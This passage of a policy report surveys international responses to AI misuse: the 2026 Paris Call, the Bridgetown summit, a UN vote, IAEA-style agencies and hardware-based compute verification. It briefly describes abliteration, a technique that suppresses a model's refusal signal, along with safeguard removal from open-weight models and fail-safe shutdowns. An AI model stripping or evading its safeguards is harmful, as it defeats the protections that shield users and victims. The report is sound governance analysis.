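President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the most detailed new promise about misuse on 9 November 2026, after a meeting with government leaders, companies and researchers. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The declaration is not legally binding, and its signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

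**Independent evaluation.** The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for testing frontier models, especially for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. They agree to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation.

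That clause leaves nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard. The developers' own clause is also weaker, because it says they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough.

Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which is a weaker commitment than having one. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. This could be one of the more useful clauses, because an employee may know about a dangerous gap in the safeguards long before any regulator does.

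On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that somebody will remove the safeguards. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. No company promises to test for this before publishing a model's weights, or to withhold a model that fails.

Developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is an improvement because the Medicare agent was internal.

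But the text doesn't specify when or how quickly a developer must use these mechanisms, or whether any government can demand it. The means already exist, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, but E needs someone to have a duty to use them against its attacker. The words "within their control" also exclude published weights and stolen copies.

**Incident alerts.** The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They also recognise the value of better reporting on serious cyber incidents, loss-of-control incidents and early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The clause sets no deadline, lists no contact points and doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. OpenAI waited 30 days before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, and signing this clause would not commit it to report sooner next time.

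**Damage across borders.** Governments recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This clause directly addresses E's problem and is the only one on recovery, but it creates no right to compensation. It gives two reasons for such laws: protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict, because a low cap on liability would give companies certainty but limit what victims could recover.

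The Call applies the principle of responsibility to everyone in the AI ecosystem according to their role, but it has no clause on compute providers. A provider that rented chips to an anonymous attacker would not break any specific promise in it.

### Who signed, and does it have teeth?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the first six states to sign. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) adds four research and civil society groups, including LawZero and SaferAI. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. By the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Macron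 counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The United States did not sign the Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November. Of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on the early lists of signatories. Several leading developers therefore backed the Call, but the United States and China, the two governments with the most power to make developers comply, did not.

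The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports, and her article points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are correct, since under the text a developer could disclose that its model was able to take over hospital networks and still release it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

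As a remedy, Macron has suggested making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of market access. That would put pressure on Google and Meta, which would not want to lose European customers. But a regulator can't easily enforce phrases such as "where appropriate", so somebody would first have to turn the Call into precise rules. The EU has already done much of this in its Code of Practice.

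Signatories also disagree about how similar their rules should be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could oversee models in different ways. Britain, which refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025, now wants to make AI a main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Bridgetown and the one-year appeal

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers did not plan a negotiated text. The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which they mainly ask governments, companies and funders to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools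 of chips that several countries could share.

Guterres was more ambitious, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says he wanted it to include every country and have credible, independent oversight. He wants independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, but not a single set of rules for everyone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions comparable assessments and common terminology as ways to make national systems work together.

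It is unclear how much the framework would achieve even if governments met the deadline. dpa-AFX quotes Guterres calling on them to "begin discussions", a much smaller request than finishing in a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

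The case for helping poorer countries is much stronger than the framework's prospects. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Even a strict duty to warn would not help E much if nobody there could receive the warning and act on it. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's text names no donors.

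The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, addressed intervention and recovery more directly than the published promises do. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an off switch. She wants the right to switch off a product to be a condition of buying it. A buyer can write that condition into a contract, but it would not protect Barbados from an attacker using a model that its government had never bought.

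### The November vote at the UN

Days later, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution about AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, on 25 November. Russian reports, including one by the technology outlet CNews, give 42 abstentions, and the Russian news site 72news dates the approval to 24 November. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

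The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI. It also calls for wider access to the technology in developing countries and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything.

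European governments had voted for the panel in February, so the 57 votes against should not be read as a rejection of the UN's work on AI. Some other governments also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

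Agreement had become harder to reach. About 140 countries had backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024, according to the Russian daily Vedomosti. Such General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and nothing in the reported content would oblige a state to stop an attack or pay for the damage.

### Which duty receives least?

| Agreement | Who has something to do | Prevention, intervention or recovery | Binding? | Who checks |
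|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Developers, in general terms | Prevention | No | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Prevention | No | Nobody |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN members, who promised a panel and a dialogue | Prevention, indirectly | No | UN members, in a later review |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify | Mostly prevention; limited remedies | Yes, once in force | Conference of the Parties, without penalties |
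| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that choose to report | Prevention | No | Readers of the reports; no audit |
| Network of AI institutes | Member institutes | Prevention | No | Members compare methods |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | The panel reports; states discuss | Prevention | No duties on states | General Assembly, for the panel's mandate only |
| US–China channel, 2026 | The two governments | Intervention | No | Nobody |
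| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments, developers and researchers | Mostly prevention; some intervention; one clause on recovery | No | Nobody named |
| Bridgetown Call, 2026 | Governments, companies and funders | Mostly prevention, by building capacity | No | Nobody named |
| Russian UN draft, 2026 | UN members, in general terms | Prevention, at most | No, even if adopted | Nobody |

Governments have agreed least about recovery. No agreement specifies who would pay E, how much, or where E could bring its claim. The convention relies on remedies that states already owe, and in the Paris Call governments have only recognised that they need clearer laws.

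Governments find it easier to promise to prevent disasters than to pay for them, because they can all promise prevention without knowing whether it will ever cost them anything. The cost of a promise to pay would fall mainly on the few countries with frontier developers and large data centres, which also have the most influence over the text of any agreement. Governments with nuclear reactors of their own were similarly reluctant to claim compensation after Chernobyl.

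Existing agreements cover intervention somewhat better, but only formally. The US–China channel and the Paris Call both deal with incidents under way, but neither sets a deadline for giving a warning or obliges anyone to answer a request from a third country. Prevention gets the most attention, though mostly through promises to test models and report on them. If AI is misused to make biological or chemical weapons, Security Council Resolution 1540 is still a firmer basis for E's claims than any of these newer texts.

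### The UN, small groups or the two powers?

In September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international talks must not "drift toward global governance". China called for restrictions and close cooperation. According to CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that some major powers opposed this in an attempt to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

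The Center on International Cooperation says governments are working at three levels: groups of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and UN processes open to all countries. Disagreement keeps returning because each level has something the others lack.

Supporters of the UN can argue that AI misuse may harm any country, so every country should have a say in the rules. The Security Council is also the only body that can bind all states at once, and it could adopt an AI equivalent of Resolution 1540. But the United States or China could veto it. No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but such resolutions don't create obligations. American officials also argue that authoritarian governments would use international bodies to spread their own system of surveillance and control. That concern has some basis, given who sponsored the November draft, but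 it is a weak objection to an advisory panel that democracies in Europe and Asia supported.

Small groups can agree faster and in more detail. Nearly 200 governments would be unlikely to negotiate a clause on shutting models down during training. Members of a small group can also exchange sensitive test results with governments they trust. But an attacker can work from a country outside the group, and E may be outside it too. The Paris Call is open to new signatories partly to reduce this problem, but signatures from countries without developers or data centres do little to control the supply of dangerous models.

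A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, including the Chinese ones that publish powerful open-weight models. If the two governments agreed on strict testing and enforced it, they would probably prevent more misuse than all the other agreements combined. But they would be writing rules that affect everyone else's safety while each had its own intelligence services to protect. Other countries would have no part in the negotiations and no right to a warning unless the two governments chose to give them one.

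The United States accepts some forms of cooperation. It endorsed the G7 declaration in May and agreed to the channel with China in September, and the previous administration signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024. But it has resisted a universal body with authority over AI. For E, the most realistic near-term improvement may be a narrow promise that doesn't require such a body, in which home and host states agree to warn any country under attack and act on its requests for help, whether or not it belongs to their group.

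## Which international institutions have been proposed, and would they work?

Governments can promise to warn country E without creating a new institution. But if E wants to know whether home state D tests its developers' models, or whether host state B knows who rents its chips, an outsider has to check. Researchers have designed institutions to do this, mostly borrowing from nuclear arms control. Most of these researchers worried more about dangerous training runs than about criminals using rented servers.

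### What needs an international rule at all?

International rules are slow to agree and hard to change, so governments should keep them for problems they can't solve alone. Chesterman (2021) argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that existing legislatures, regulators and courts can deal with most uses of AI. A duty to prevent or stop misuse probably needs an international rule if a failure in one country injures people in another, if strict rules in one country would only drive dangerous customers to a country with lax rules, or if a state under attack needs evidence or powers that another state holds.

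A duty to warn E easily passes this test, and so does a duty to preserve records and close accounts when E asks. Identity checks on people who rent servers need a common minimum, because a criminal can choose the most careless provider. Tests before a developer publishes a model's weights also need a common minimum, because copies reach every country at once. E is responsible for keeping hospital backups, though it may need help paying for them.

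Limits on training are different. D could impose them alone, but it probably won't if it thinks a rival will keep training. It would want proof that the rival has stopped too, and the need for that proof is the main reason for the more ambitious designs.

### An inspection agency

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body to control all atomic power, from raw materials to power stations. The Soviet Union refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested instead that states get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up seeking the bomb. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and inspects nuclear facilities.

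Chesterman wants a similar bargain for AI. His agency would aim for worldwide membership, and a smaller board of states would oversee its work. It would police a few red lines, including bans on weapons without meaningful human control and on AI that nobody can contain. The one most relevant to misuse would require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would also receive notice of emergencies and help coordinate the response. In extreme cases the UN Security Council could act, unless a permanent member vetoed it.

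With traceability, E would know whom to contact, but a criminal can remove a digital signature from an open-weight model. Chesterman accepts that skilled actors would evade the rule and that it may be impossible to identify them afterwards.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the agency a stronger sanction. The agency would write common safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and might later inspect data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would not export large quantities of leading AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the rule for long. Exports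 could resume once the state complied.

Belfield thinks the likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. He cites the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of espionage. The threat to withhold chips should work well on a host state such as B that wants to keep its data centres up to date. It is much weaker against the United States, which is home to most frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply.

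Belfield compares his agency with a lighter design that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which an organisation certifies countries and leaves them to supervise companies. The lighter design seems better suited to preventing misuse. An inspector can ask whether B makes its providers check customers and whether anyone there answers E's calls at night, without understanding every computing job in the country.

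### A brake on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" meant to stop anyone training a model above an agreed amount of compute. It combines a register of chips, customer checks, production quotas and limits built into the hardware. The paper leaves open who would run it, and mentions the G7, the OECD, the UN or an alliance of chip-producing states. States that accepted the limits would keep safe access to useful AI. If a state or company broke the rules, the authority running the system could revoke licences or disable chips, and governments could restrict trade.

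One of the hardware limits, *offline licensing*, gives each chip a budget of operations. When the budget runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence, which can arrive on a memory stick if the chip has no internet connection. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% utilisation and has a budget of 10^21:

10^21 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

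Refusing to renew the licences would therefore halt a months-long training run after at most 29 days of computing. It would not save E's hospitals, because an attack of about 2 × 10^20 operations, enough for a large model to process a billion fragments of text, would use only a fifth of one chip's budget. A shorter licence would stop attackers sooner, but every hospital and university would depend on constant approval.

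### Building it together

Several states could also train frontier models together. Yoshua Bengio and others published a blueprint for multinational development in 2025, and Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, merge the remaining projects into it and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would share access to the chips they need. He argues that training at a few well-guarded sites would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than training by large companies or single governments.

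The partners would have to agree on safeguards before they could release anything. They could also shut down a hosted model without having to order a private company to do it. But a thief who broke into the shared site could take the most capable model, and the partnership would have no control over open-weight models from countries outside it.

| Design | Members | Main powers | What members gain | After a breach |
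|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency | Open to all states, with a smaller board | Red lines, safety standards, emergency notices | Help with peaceful uses of AI | Political pressure; Security Council in extreme cases |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably American allies, without China | Common standards, monitoring, later inspections | Leading chips | No new chips until the state complies |
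| Pause button | Undecided | Compute limits, licences, chip register, quotas | Safe access to useful AI | Licences revoked, chips disabled, trade restricted |
| Joint project | United States and allies, in Belfield's version | Training and controlling its own models | A share in the chips and the results | Presumably loss of access |

All four designs concentrate on prevention. Chesterman's emergency notices would help with intervention, and the joint project could intervene against misuse of its own models. None of the four provides money to repair E's hospitals.

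### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear material and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, and both come from expensive factories, but the chip supply is more concentrated. Belfield says 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide, because it may use as much power as a city.

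The nuclear comparison is weaker for misuse. Nuclear material is radioactive, which helps border guards find it, and nobody can copy it over the internet. Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible by pointing out that training still needs enormous amounts of equipment. That is a good answer for training, but criminals can start from a model that has already been trained.

The politics also differ, because governments created the IAEA while people still remembered Hiroshima. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that nothing comparable had happened with AI. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed governments but did not come close to Hiroshima. The IAEA also took about 13 years to agree on its standard model for inspections, while two of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 came three months apart.

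The IAEA's record suggests that an AI agency could expose cheating, but its members would have to decide what to do about it. In the 1990s the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons.

### Declaring chips and checking records

Verification would begin with a register of leading chips. Each chip would get a unique identity at the factory, and every seller would report who bought it. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last registered holder would be responsible.

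States may resist this for fear of being blamed. Chesterman recalls that governments opposed an IAEA database of nuclear materials, partly because others might hold them responsible if terrorists used their material. B could have the same worry about a register that shows whose chips were used to attack E.

The register also has to show where the chips are. A trusted server can send a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion may have delayed it. A chip smuggled to China would answer tens of milliseconds later than one in Europe, not a few microseconds later as Belfield writes, so a false location is much easier to detect than his figure implies.

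Next, inspectors would compare the register with the machines in the building, and then with power use, shipping documents and customer accounts. They don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing or altered and inspectors check *k* at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of a large data centre's chips are fake, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can't watch every site continuously, and they can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by reading a power meter.

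### Chips that report on themselves, and a tap on the cable

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip, and could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than 10^26 operations" without revealing the model. If somebody forced the enclosure open, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

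The same processor could enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For example, it might require a software update every three months and block the chip without one. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection, because neither China nor the United States would trust a secret device made by the other. They are confident that some version can work, but say early versions may have to be less secure.

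Another method checks the data going in and out of a group of connected chips, called a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how it would work:

1. Inspectors make sure that all data passes through monitored cables.
2. A device on each cable computes a *hash* of the data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data and does not reveal what the data says.
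3. The inspectors store the hashes, and the operator stores the full data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and demand the matching data.
5. The data goes to a separate, secure cluster, which repeats the computing and checks that it matches what the operator declared. The inspectors learn the result but don't see the data.

An optical splitter lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. The device also rewrites technical details, such as message timing, that an operator could use to hide information. The two sides therefore don't need a single processor that both trust, which is an advantage when they are rivals. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. They have not designed the replay system in the fifth step, and repeating an AI computation exactly is difficult.

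Random checks would catch large-scale cheating. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would detect false reports with 96% probability if one record in a thousand were false. But if an attack on E accounted for one record in a million, the same number of checks would find it only about 0.3% of the time. The system would be much more useful if E could tell the inspectors when the attack happened, so they could request the data from those minutes.

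### How ready is any of this?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 methods on a scale from deployable to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Deployable now | Labour-intensive, and not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough estimates | Cannot identify the work |
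| Chip register | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Depends on honest reports and audits |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software | Stronger protection against tampering needs more research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No tested prototype |
| Chips that certify their own work | Needs research and development | Existing systems could not yet cover large groups of AI chips |
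| Training that several states must approve electronically | Speculative | No prototype |
| Hashing a cluster's traffic | Design published in June 2026, after Ansari's ratings | Does not cover chips outside the cluster |

The methods a treaty between rivals would most need are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that developing features built into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use another four. But Al Ramiah and colleagues think offline licensing could reach existing chips through a software update within a year. They admit that a well-resourced actor might tamper with the software version, so it would suit friendly states better than rivals.

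Ansari also argues that perfect protection is unnecessary. A government with specialised laboratories could probably break open a single chip, but doing that to thousands would be extremely expensive and leave traces. A back door added at the factory is the greater danger, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

### The chips nobody declared

Cankaya and colleagues expressly leave undeclared chips out of their design, and data from a declared cluster cannot show what is happening in another building. Inspectors would have to look for hidden sites using trade records, unusual power use, heat visible from satellites and tips from employees. They could also compare the number of chips that factories made with the number in the register.

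Even a small discrepancy could matter. Suppose factories have made a million chips like the one above, but the register lists only 990,000. At 40% utilisation, the missing 10,000 could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. These chips would need fast connections and a lot of power, which inspectors could look for. Spreading the chips across several sites would make them harder to find, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters by linking computers on different continents.

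Eight missing chips could be enough for misuse. Inspectors won't find every eight-chip server, and a register can't list machines bought before it existed. Verification can help enforce limits on training and show that large providers keep proper records, but it can't assure E that nobody is running a dangerous model.

Time may also be short. Ansari estimates that advances in distributed training and new chip factories outside today's leading countries could end the current leverage over chips between about 2032 and 2036.

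### A shared pool of chips

Suppose six small states act on the Bridgetown proposal for regional pools of chips. They buy 2,000 chips, install them in B and let universities, hospitals and companies apply to use them. Criminals steal a student's account and run an open-weight model on the pool to attack E.

The pool's managers would not notice this from the amount of compute, because the student's account needs only one server. They would certainly know if someone tried to train a frontier model, since reaching 10^25 operations would take all 2,000 chips about 145 days.

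Who is responsible to E depends first on the pool's legal form. If the members create an organisation with its own legal personality, the relevant rules are the International Law Commission's 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations. These are not a treaty, and they rest on less practice than the Articles on State Responsibility. Under the 2011 Articles, the organisation is responsible for what its officials and agents do in their roles if that conduct breaches the organisation's obligations. If B lends it technicians who remain B's officials, their conduct counts as the organisation's to the extent that the organisation has effective control over it.

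Because the criminals' attack is not an act of the pool, E would have to show that the pool broke a duty of its own, for instance by ignoring a warning. States disagree about whether due diligence binds even them in cyberspace, so E could not safely assume that it binds an organisation. The members could remove the doubt by writing the duty into the founding treaty.

Membership alone does not make the six states responsible for the pool's wrongful acts. Under Article 62, a member is responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Under other articles, members can also be responsible if they knowingly help the organisation break the law or use it to avoid their own obligations. When the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds, English courts refused to make its member states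 pay them.

E would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' claims because of the UN's immunity. E could still accuse B of breaching its own duty as the host state, if that duty exists.

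E may be better off if the members run the pool through a joint committee with no separate legal personality. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom once administered Nauru together, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate. Australia later settled. E could similarly hold a single member responsible for the committee's decisions, provided the court had jurisdiction. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer a separate organisation, so E's protection should not depend on which form they choose.

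The founding agreement would need rules on at least these points:

- **Users.** The pool verifies every user's identity, and an institution in a member state vouches for them. Anyone who wants to run a dangerous model without its safeguards needs special approval.
- **Suspension.** The operator can close an account immediately, without a vote of the six governments. A panel reviews the decision within days, so that a member can't use a false alarm to shut out a rival's researchers.
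- **Warnings and records.** Somebody answers calls at any hour, including from states outside the pool. The operator keeps access records and gives the injured state the relevant ones quickly.
- **The host.** B can order an emergency shutdown but may not search other members' data or keep the machines after a political quarrel.
- **Payment.** The pool carries insurance and waives its immunity for damage claims. The members agree in advance how to share any costs that the insurance doesn't cover.

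Small states would spend less applying these rules to one pool than to six data centres. Their suppliers could add their own conditions, since the pool would probably use American chips and might need American export licences.

### Access without proliferation

Poorer countries have a strong claim to more compute because they need it to run open-weight models themselves and to find weaknesses in their own networks. Without it, they also have little say in the rules. Ansari cites research that distinguishes a "Compute South", which is poorly placed to shape how AI develops, from a "Compute Desert", which has almost no prospect of using compute to influence AI's development.

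Belfield admits that his chip agreement could face the same complaint as the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries with a dangerous capability from those without it. A poorer country might reasonably ask why it should accept inspections when the United States and China inspect themselves. The agreement would be much easier to defend if the countries that make and control the chips followed the same rules as everyone else.

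The fear of proliferation also has a basis in nuclear history. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI chips are even easier to repurpose, because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also be used for a cyberattack on a hospital, with no change to the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues propose *controlled deployment* to meet both concerns. A developer would encrypt its model so that it ran only on particular sealed chips in another country, with its safeguards switched on. The users could not copy the model, and the developer could not read their requests. In one version the developer could not withdraw access, so a country using the model would not have to fear a shutdown like the one in June 2026.

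This would protect the weights better than publishing them, but it would make misuse harder to stop. If access is private and irrevocable, the developer can't see an attack on E or close the attacker's account. The safeguards on the sealed chips would have to work without the developer watching, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around such safeguards.

A regional pool could take over part of the developer's job. Its operator could suspend one user, but would need approval from several states, including some from the region, to cut off a whole country. Automated filters inside the sealed system could alert the operator to suspicious requests without sending everyone's data abroad. The hardware isn't ready for such a system, but a pool could start with hosted models, ordinary identity checks and a contract that limits when the developer may withdraw service. Members would receive chips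 and defensive tools in return for promising to answer when E calls.
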